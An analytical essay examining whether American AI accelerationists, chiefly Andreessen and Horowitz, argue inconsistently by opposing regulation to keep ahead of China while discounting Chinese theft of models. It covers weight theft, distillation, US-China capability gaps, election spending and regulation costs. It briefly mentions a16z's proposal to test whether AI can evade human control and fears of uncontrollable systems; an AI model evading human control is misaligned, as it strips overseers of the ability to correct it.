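# Opposing AI regulation because of China while discounting the risk of Chinese theft

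## The people, the technology and the two claims

Several American venture investors and technology advocates oppose laws that would restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). One of their main arguments is that the United States is ahead of China and will lose its lead if it restricts its own developers while China does not. Some of the same people have shown much less concern that China might steal American AI by breaking into a laboratory's network or recruiting an employee. Critics call this inconsistent. Whether the critics are right depends on what each person has claimed and on technical facts that determine what theft could achieve.

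The claim about regulation, or the China argument, is that legislators should reject regulation because it would make the United States lose its lead over China. The claim about theft is harder to define because people discount theft for different reasons. A person may think that theft is unlikely, that nothing can prevent it, or that the thief would gain little, and evidence against one of these beliefs may not count against the others. Marc Andreessen, the best-known person to make both claims, has said he assumes that the theft is already complete. His remark is a form of the futility claim, which holds that nobody can keep American AI secrets from China, or that China already has them.

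### The people and firms

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, among other things. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups and described American technology supremacy as a "first class political issue". They promised to support or oppose politicians of either party based only on how those politicians treated startups. Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and coaches new companies, opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024.

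Besides these firms, there are advocates in and near government. David Sacks, a venture investor and White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2026 that Chinese progress showed the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. People with such views are often called "accelerationists", which here means those who want AI to be developed and spread faster, with few legal limits on its development.

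Investors disagree with one another, and some favour secrecy. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, argued against open release in 2024 and asked whether anyone would have published the Manhattan Project. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called openly released models "inherently decelerationist" and said he was surprised that accelerationists like them. Andreessen's statements about theft are therefore not evidence of what Khosla, Sacks or Y Combinator believes.

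### Weights, and four ways to gain from another developer's AI

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training finds good values for them, which is slow and expensive. The weights can then be stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without having trained it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial hard drive.

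Developers release models with either closed or open weights. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file on servers it controls and sells access to the model's answers, through a subscription or an interface that customers' software can call. With open weights, it publishes the file. *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) says open models attract users because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them to their own data and pay far less. Publication is also permanent, and users can remove a model's safeguards and share copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Many people call these models "open source", although the developer can keep its training data and methods private.

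A rival can gain from American AI in at least four ways, and they differ a good deal in difficulty and reward.

*Weight theft* means copying a developer's unpublished weights without permission, by intrusion or through an insider. The thief needs access to the machines that hold the file, a way to move terabytes out without setting off an alarm, and enough chips to run the model. The stolen model is as capable as the original was on the day of the copy, lacks any filters the developer runs around its own service, and can be trained further. But the file does not contain the method used to produce it, so the copy becomes outdated as the developer trains a successor.

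*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, such as which network design works, which mixture of data works, and which promising experiments failed. Much of this fits in a document or in one engineer's memory, so a spy can steal it and staff can carry it to a new employer. The recipient still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model, but gets more from each chip, and may do so again with later models. Moonshot says that design changes, together with better training and data recipes, let Kimi K3 convert computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Interconnects reported. Moonshot described some of these changes publicly, but a gain of that size would be worth stealing if a rival kept it secret.

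*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires no access to the weights, only to the answers, which any paying customer has. The resulting model imitates the stronger one best in the skills that the collected answers display. As Chan points out, sellers struggle to block the practice because they cannot easily tell an industrial campaign from legitimate heavy use. One defence is to hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, since a student model learns more from that text than from the answer alone. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea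 Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Finally, a rival can download what others publish. This requires an internet connection and some chips, and it is legal within the terms of the licence. Published weights, like stolen ones, provide a complete working model, but the developer chooses which model to release and everyone else gets it too. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Research papers are just as freely available. Academics introduced an efficient network design called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024, and by mid-2026 leading models, including Chinese ones, used related designs. American companies now download Chinese models too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one.

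ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The difference of roughly seven months includes gains from lawful imitation as well as espionage, so it does not show how much China has gained by theft alone.

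### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The lead is the number of months by which American AI is ahead of Chinese AI on a stated measure. To calculate it, evaluators give models from both countries the same tests, take the score of the best Chinese model, and look up when an American model first reached that score.

The most fully documented recent figure is a lag of about eight months, from the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had examined, and found that it performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is a curve that turns any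 number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar figure with its own index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

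Other reports describe the gap between American and Chinese models as almost closed. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported that Stanford University's AI Index declared it "effectively closed" in April 2026 because the top American model had led by only 2.7% in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence used the LiveBench benchmark to put the gap at 3% in October, down from 9% in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

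These percentages are compatible with the estimates in months, because a small difference in score can correspond to a long delay when strong models all score near the top of a test. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5 on a well-known set of science questions, but 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had built and never published. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, which is a reason to prefer its figure, though The Decoder suspected the agency of a political agenda. The Decoder also noted that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, whereas CAISI found a widening one.

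The gap seemed to shrink in the summer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the gap was six to 12 months, until Kimi K3 arrived in July and ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Interconnects cut its estimate to three to five months. By mid-September newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth. It had also done much worse on hacking than on general tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

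The newest standings show China further behind. On 27 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That gap is 28%, compared with Bloomberg's figure of 3% about a month earlier, but part of the change is due to Artificial Analysis revising its tests in between. The article's headline figure of "up to nine months" is a projection of how far Chinese models might fall behind under tighter chip rules and defences against distillation. Nobody has yet measured a gap of that size this autumn. Most of the evidence fits a US lead of about six to eight months on broad tests, with the shorter estimates from July as a plausible low point.

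### The gap between open and closed models

News reports often confuse this lead with the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, wherever their developers are based. Epoch AI put that gap at four months on average between January and May 2026. In July, UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills alone, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NDTV presented the UK AISI result as a measure of China's progress against America, and Tom's Hardware cited what appears to be Barry's figure as a gap in intelligence generally.

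The gap between the countries is easy to confuse with the gap between open and closed models because the strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. While that lasts, the gap between the countries cannot be larger than the gap between open and closed models on the same test, because China's best model is at least as good as its best open one. CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four must therefore differ because of the tests and the models compared. The two gaps would diverge if Chinese companies kept their best models closed, as Alibaba has done with its large Qwen 4 model, or if an American company released the weights of a frontier model.

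If China stole an American model and used it in secret, the real gap between the two countries would shrink, but the gap between open and closed models would not, and no public ranking would record the change. Rankings compare models that developers have released or opened to testers. A thief inside a laboratory might steal a model that the public has not seen, and gain more than the published lead.

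## The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China

The China argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States has much to lose if Chinese AI overtakes American AI.
2. Regulation would slow American developers.
3. China would not slow its own developers to match.
4. The United States should therefore reject regulation.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises unless the delay would be long compared with the lead, and losing the lead would be worse than whatever the rule prevents. A rule that delays American developers by a week will not erase a lead of six to eight months. Even a month's delay may be worthwhile if the rule prevents a greater harm.

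### What China might lead in

People who make this argument differ on what China would win. In the capability version, China would build the most capable model. In the diffusion version, it would put AI to use more widely, at home and in the countries that buy its technology. In the open-model version, it would publish the models that everyone else, including Americans, builds on.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023, Andreessen argued for both building more capable AI and spreading its use. He considered five fears about AI and rejected four: that it would kill people, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He agreed that AI would help criminals and hostile governments, but he thought existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI were the right response. He wrote that the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and the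 West would not. He proposed the same strategy that Ronald Reagan had taken toward the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." He wanted large companies and startups to be free to build AI as fast as they could, and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers.

Most of the harm Andreessen described would come from the diffusion of AI. He expected China to use it to control its own population and to spread it abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He wanted American companies, scientists and governments to work together to prevent this. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that Andreessen seemed to welcome government when it paid people like him and to reject it only when it regulated them. The China passage was also useful in Washington. A month later, Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C.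 ‘go very differently’*, reported that Andreessen had noticed policy conversations there changed once China came up.

*The Little Tech Agenda* connects America's lead to a16z's own business of funding startups. Andreessen and Horowitz argued that technological, economic and military strength reinforce one another, and that startups have always led American technology. They said established companies lobby for rules that new competitors cannot afford to follow, a practice known as regulatory capture. If so, a rule could weaken the country without slowing the largest developers, because it would stop their future rivals from growing.

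By March 2025 the firm had turned these ideas into advice for the White House. *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) warned that the United States risked losing its lead, particularly to China, unless small companies could compete with large ones. It recommended that the law punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone, much as the law forbids using a computer to hurt someone but does not dictate how to build one. It also recommended that the federal government, not the states, set any rules for models. On China, it cited DeepSeek's R1 model as a sign that other nations might catch up if America neglected competitiveness. But DeepSeek caught up when no American developer needed the government's permission to train or release a model, so R1 is not evidence that regulation lets China catch up.

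In 2026 a16z used the open-model version of this argument to promote its podcast. *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) introduced an interview with Beyang Liu, the chief technology officer of the coding company Sourcegraph. It claimed that every competitive open coding model Liu's team had tested could be traced to a Chinese laboratory, and that "regulatory fear" had killed open-source development in America. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the introduction to an April episode, blamed the Biden administration's preference for closed models. It warned that Chinese weights carry Chinese values, which affect, for example, how a model answers questions about Tiananmen Square. Both texts are advertising copy and may overstate what Liu and Horowitz said.

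a16z's claim that Chinese models dominate open AI has better support than its explanation that fear of regulation held American companies back. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after Meta's Llama 3, contrary to a16z's statement that American companies then went silent. Chinese developers publish their weights despite being subject to binding AI rules in China. An American company may also keep a model closed because it earns more by selling access, and a16z offers no evidence that fear of regulation mattered more.

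Different rules threaten different parts of the lead. Testing requirements for the largest developers could delay the most capable model, while rules on how hospitals or employers use AI could slow diffusion. Making developers liable for what other people do with published weights could discourage open release. A good objection to one of these rules may not apply to another.

### The argument in election campaigns

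Politicians and companies well beyond a16z have used the China argument, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted, and offered voluntary cooperation on national security in return. Even Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic supports tougher rules, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

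The accelerationists' main electoral organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC that began work in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 by its own count, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The main committee raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from a16z and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

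Brockman later backed out of a second gift of $25 million and said the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz kept giving, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts their contributions over the election cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. On the other side, Public First Action, which wants more government oversight of AI, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

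Leading the Future wants a single national framework in place of differing state laws, but it does not campaign against all regulation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it endorsed three Democrats who had each said that AI needs regulating. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the framework should increase American employment and win the race against China. But the committee planned to use its advertisements to talk about subjects that voters already cared about, such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant leaving out AI altogether.

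A nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, addressed the public about China more directly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its purpose as advertising for federal rather than state regulation. The group does not have to disclose its donors. WIRED later reported that a campaign linked to the group was paying social media influencers to promote American AI. The influencers were also encouraged to present China's progress as a threat to American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 the group had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres.

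The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who backed AI regulation and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who promised not to be guided by either side. In a press report reposted by the campaign group Encode, Dean Ball suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, because Lasher wants a moratorium on data centres. Ball's point is a serious one for someone worried about China, because a halt to construction could set American developers back far more than a duty to test and report.

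The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that dozens of the network's candidates won in the November 2026 midterms, but most of those in competitive races lost. The most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where two allied committees spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. The Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, kept his seat. These figures come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which cited TechCrunch and also reported that the network spent $27.38 million on primaries.

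The election results are poor evidence of how voters judge the China argument, because Democrats won widely for many reasons and the network chose to advertise on other subjects. The network also took few risks. The two largest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS relayed.

### How much a lead of months is worth

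Abiri, a law professor in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the policy makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead can last, that rules slow development enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than lightly governed AI takes away.

Abiri disputes that a lead would last, citing Stanford figures in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. He attributes this to models and research being published openly, researchers moving between employers, and costs falling rapidly. Training a model as good as GPT-3, for instance, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later.

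But a small gap in scores can still mean a delay of months, and Epoch AI put the average lag at seven months. Chinese developers matched each American model fairly soon, but by then American developers had built a better one. So a lead can last for years even though no single capability stays exclusive for long.

The value of such a lead depends on what one expects from AI. Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety rules, thinks it could be extremely valuable if AI is approaching superintelligence (systems far more capable than people), because the leading country would get there first. Andreessen's argument in his essay does not depend on AI reaching any such threshold. He mainly fears that other countries will adopt Chinese surveillance technology. They will buy it over many years, and price and availability may matter more than a few months' lead in capability.

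Abiri's remaining objection is that the winner of an unregulated race also faces its dangers. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help for people who want to make biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The adversary gets the same capabilities a few months later. This is a reason to weigh the lead against these harms when judging a rule, but it supports only rules that would prevent some of them.

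### What regulation would cost American developers

Alexander estimated the delay that regulation would cause in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Ball. In his summary, they would require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. Developers would also have to protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

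He first estimated the cost of the tests. Two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate, and he allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so at the lower figure the tests would add 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in all. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he thought campaigners would ask for next.

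Alexander then applied this 2% to the American advantage in computing power, which he put at ten to one. If every training run costs 2% more, the same money buys a model 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8, times as large as China's best. He equated the tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. If progress rises with the logarithm of computing power, a 2% increase in cost shortens that lead by log₁₀(1.02), or about 0.9%, which is three to six days.

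That answer is only as reliable as the 1% figure, which unnamed staff suggested, and it counts every burden only as money. A compulsory 30-day wait can delay a release by 30 days even if it costs almost nothing. Alexander also considered the case in which he was wrong by a factor of ten and legislators imposed ten such burdens. Together they would double the cost of training and halve the American advantage to five to one. On the same logarithmic scale, that halving amounts to roughly four to seven months, which is close to the entire measured lead. His estimate is therefore a good defence of the bills he priced, but not of a long series of heavier ones.

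Alexander replies that chips matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Open sales of advanced chips to China would cut the advantage to about two to one. Alexander complains that David Sacks opposes safety regulation because of China and has also worked to loosen chip controls. Defenders of chip sales say the sales discourage China from learning to make its own chips, an argument Alexander calls historically naive.

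Abiri makes the bolder claim that well-designed regulation speeds up innovation. He reports that 67% of companies in a trial of the US government's AI Risk Management Framework said it had streamlined their internal reviews. He also reports that funding rose by 15% for participants in a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under a regulator's supervision. But firms chose to enter both programmes, so neither result measures how a compulsory rule affects a firm that would rather avoid it. Abiri also praises American drug regulators for cutting their median approval time from 26.6 months to 9.9. But a 9.9-month wait for approval would set an AI developer back by more than the whole American lead over China.

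a16z responds to estimates like Alexander's by arguing that small companies would suffer most. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that some startups have no lawyers, so a complicated reporting rule could make it harder for them to compete. The arithmetic supports them if a rule applies to everyone, since $25 million is a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run but a quarter of the cost of a $100 million one. But this is a weak objection to the bills whose costs Alexander estimated, because those bills are aimed at the biggest companies. Ramaswamy and colleagues also say that startups created all the recent cutting-edge AI products. This is plausible only if startups include OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford lawyers.

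The reply is stronger against rules on the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required institutions that use AI to make decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander himself thinks that these requirements could scare small businesses away from AI and stifle some startups. He considers this the more serious danger because he expects China to compete by using slightly weaker models in factories, schools and drones.

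Investors may also hesitate to fund a company whose legal duties differ between states or could change next year. Ramaswamy and colleagues want federal leadership partly because it would resolve this uncertainty. Abiri agrees that uncertainty about liability paralyses companies, but he takes it as a reason to write clear rules soon.

### Whether China would slow down

Chinese AI developers have rules to obey, although some versions of the China argument assume they don't. Since August 2023 China's measures on generative AI have required providers to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed the assessment, according to research that Abiri cites. Later models passed within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard.

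Beijing has also adjusted its rules to protect its industry. The final version of the 2023 measures dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand for truthful output. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri quotes, calls China's approach "strategically lenient". Content control remained strict, however. China therefore accepts some delay for political control but seems reluctant to accept more for safety.

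None of this suggests that China would copy American restraint. Its government has warned against international frameworks that might contain its AI development. Alexander hopes that American seriousness about safety would strengthen Chinese officials who share the concern, but he offers this only as a possibility. It is therefore reasonable to assume that China would not match a slowdown if the United States acted alone. That assumption is a weaker objection to a treaty binding both countries, which the campaign group Pause AI is asking for.

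Chinese developers might still slow down without meaning to. If they gain as much from following American work as ChinaTalk estimated, slower American progress would leave them with less to follow, so they would be delayed too, though by less. The American lead would then shrink by less than the full delay that regulation caused.

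## What they have said about espionage and theft

If a lead of six to eight months is valuable enough to justify rejecting safety rules, then a thief who could shorten it ought to matter too. Accelerationists have discussed that thief in different ways, and their statements fall into five kinds:

- *Theft is unlikely.* China is not trying hard to steal American AI, or would fail if it tried.
- *Secrecy is futile.* Spies will succeed whatever the laboratories do, or have succeeded already. This is the futility claim.
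- *Stolen AI is worth little.* China could take a model or a method but would gain little from it, perhaps because it would soon be out of date.
- *The copying is not theft.* Chinese developers learn from American AI by means that are lawful or ought to be, such as reading published papers or training on answers they have paid for.
- *Silence.* The speaker discusses China and regulation at some length and does not mention theft.

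A person can hold more than one of these views, though someone who believes China has already stolen everything cannot easily call theft unlikely. Silence about theft is harder to interpret than a stated view. Someone may leave theft out because they think it is unimportant, because they think nothing can be done about it, or because they were writing about something else.

### The argument between Khosla and Andreessen

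The statement critics quote most comes from a quarrel on X in March 2024, which Confino (2024) reported at length in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, which he had helped found, for breaking its founding agreement. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company and called the lawsuits a distraction from its work. Andreessen accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source".

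Khosla replied on 2 March by asking, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He wrote that AI was the more serious of the two for national security, and that the United States was in a technological and economic war with China that it had to win.

The next day Andreessen accepted the comparison for the sake of argument. He asked readers to assume that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, that the country should handle it like the Manhattan Project, and that the specific risk was the Chinese Communist Party gaining access to it. Taking OpenAI as his example, he said security on the Manhattan Project's level would mean rigorous vetting of staff, constant internal surveillance and hardened buildings with armed guards day and night. He saw instead "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", where a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. His "own assumption"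 was that China had fully penetrated all such American laboratories and was "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code right now". He ended: "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

He then replied to his own post: "Of course every part of this is absurd." He wrote that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", and that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue it. He also said the state should not own AI companies, either in law or in effect.

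Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, introduced Andreessen as a man worried about Chinese spies but reported that he did not want the government to intervene. By Hetzner's account, Andreessen was mocking OpenAI's move to closed development and attacking people like Khosla as "AI authoritarians". Confino likewise took the first post to be more of a thought exercise than a policy argument, although anyone who saw only that post would take Andreessen for a supporter of nationalisation.

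Musk also agreed that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP", although he was suing the company at the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that some people were citing military and economic security to lobby governments to ban or limit open-source AI. He was questioning their motives, which doesn't settle whether the security problem is real.

Khosla wrote that national help with cybersecurity should be both "given and required" for the most advanced AI. He also told Andreessen that nobody should slow such AI down, because "enemy nation states are orders of magnitude bigger danger". Although he had money in the company he was defending, and secrecy suited its business, he does not fit the pattern that critics describe, because he takes theft seriously while making the China argument against slowing AI.

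### Which parts Andreessen meant

Andreessen's post is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that accepts an opponent's premise in order to draw a conclusion the opponent will not want. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that AI is like the atomic bomb, as Khosla says.
2. The country should then guard AI as it guarded the bomb.
3. The laboratories have nothing like that security, and China is probably inside them already.
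4. The government should therefore take over OpenAI.
5. That is absurd, so AI is not like the atomic bomb.

Andreessen compared AI to the bomb only for the sake of argument, and he rejected both the comparison and nationalisation. But the argument works only if the laboratories really were poorly guarded. If OpenAI had been well guarded, Khosla could have accepted the comparison and replied that the company was already doing what it required.

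The wording also suggests that he meant what he said about security. He introduced the supposition with "Let's assume, for discussion", but the account of poor security with "In fact", and he called the nightly downloads his own assumption. He did not retract any of this in the points that Confino reproduced from his second post, which concern the comparison with nuclear weapons, the freedom to develop AI and the ownership of companies.

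He called "every part" absurd, which counts against this reading. He was also exaggerating for effect, and he offered no evidence of any download. It is reasonable to conclude that he believed the laboratories were poorly guarded and easy to rob. It is less certain that he literally believed in nightly downloads, and even read literally, he was reporting an assumption. Writers who quote the post should not present it as testimony that a theft took place.

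He assumed China was taking "research and code", and did not mention weights. This is closer to stealing algorithmic secrets, and if China took the material every night, it would get each new method as the laboratory developed it.

The post counts as a limited futility claim. Andreessen said that the laboratories had failed to keep their secrets, but he did not say that they could never do so. His list of vetting, surveillance and guards describes what he thought serious protection would involve. He objected to treating AI as something that warranted such measures.

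In his reductio, Andreessen moved directly from the laboratories' poor security to nationalisation, which made the conclusion easier to ridicule. Khosla's answer shows that this skipped other options. A laboratory can improve its own security, or the government can help it or require it to do so. By the end, both men had publicly agreed that the laboratories were badly protected, but only Khosla had proposed a remedy.

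Andreessen had given another reason to distrust secrecy a few weeks earlier, when he spoke to an audience from Washington at a summit his own firm held on 30 January (Conversations with Tyler, 2024, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*). The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewing him, asked why open-source AI mattered for national security. Andreessen answered that "it is really hard to do security without open source" (Cowen, 2024, *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*). He described two schools of thought about computer security over the past 50 years, one of which favors hiding the source code.

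This argument belongs to a debate about flaws in software, though people sometimes take it for a claim about spies. Programmers who publish their code let outsiders find and repair its weaknesses, and many security engineers think this works better than hoping that no attacker will notice them. The argument is weaker for a model's weights. Outsiders can test a published model, but they cannot check trillions of numbers for mistakes as they would check a program's code, and someone who steals the weights wants the numbers themselves. A company could publish the software that guards its weights while keeping the weights secret.

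### Horowitz's case against secrecy

Ben Horowitz has made a broader claim of futility than his partner. He gave a talk at Columbia University's business school, released in November 2025. His views on the subject appear in quotations, the school's paraphrase and his firm's advertising, which differ in what they attribute to him.

Columbia Business School reported that he dismissed the idea that secrecy could secure American leadership. In the school's paraphrase, even the Manhattan Project could not prevent espionage, information now spreads instantly, and America's adversaries are very good at surveillance, so clamping down on AI research would only slow innovation at home. The school quoted him as saying, "We're an open society, which means everybody can contribute." He said the way to get everybody working was to "have the technology be open and give everybody a shot at it".

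The best-known version is blunter. When a16z posted the talk in April 2026, it wrote in the summary that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". This was promotional copy, and the school's account of the talk contains no such remark. The line may reflect something Horowitz said, but there is too little evidence to quote it as his words.

His own published words about Chinese nationals are warmer. In an interview with Fortune (2025) that October, he called the relationship with China the biggest problem for which he had no easy answer. He praised the talent of Chinese Americans and spoke of "many Chinese nationals in the U.S. who are helping our companies", then turned to the difficult diplomatic situation between the countries. a16z's summary treats the presence of these employees as proof that secrets will leak, without explaining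 how employment leads to espionage. An engineer's nationality is not evidence that they pass anything to Beijing, and the summary cites no case of an employee who did.

Andreessen cited the Manhattan Project as a standard of security that AI laboratories fail to meet, which implies that they could do better. Horowitz cited it as proof that even a wartime programme with guards and secret sites failed to keep its secrets. Hetzner also recalled that Soviet spies at Los Alamos helped Moscow acquire its own bomb quickly.

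Horowitz's version matters more for policy than Andreessen's because, if he is right, better security would achieve less than its supporters expect. His is also the stronger claim. The example shows that spies can get some secrets out of a guarded programme, but his conclusion holds only if secrecy would not delay China enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

### What a16z's policy papers contain

a16z's main policy papers on AI contain a good deal about China but nothing about Chinese theft of American models. A firm drafts such papers with some thought about what it wants from government, so they are less likely to be careless than a remark on X or in a lecture.

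In the firm's published account of its advice to the White House in March 2025, for example, Ramaswamy and colleagues made proposals on regulation and also asked for access to computing power and data for startups, training for workers and support for open-source models. They did not ask the government to help protect model weights or research from spies.

Other companies raised foreign threats in the same consultation. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*, a summary of the submissions, reported that Anthropic had asked the government to encourage AI developers to share information to counter such threats. Anthropic also wanted wider export controls on chips. Foreign threats were evidently within the scope of the White House's request.

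a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is a better test, because it is the firm's fullest list of what it wants Congress to do. It has nine parts, and one of them is about "catastrophic cyber and national security risks". There a16z proposed that a government office test what AI can do in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and whether it can evade human control. It warned that AI could help hostile states, criminal organisations and individuals to attack critical infrastructure. It also wanted the government to buy advanced AI for its own defence, and banks to face fewer obstacles in using AI against attackers.

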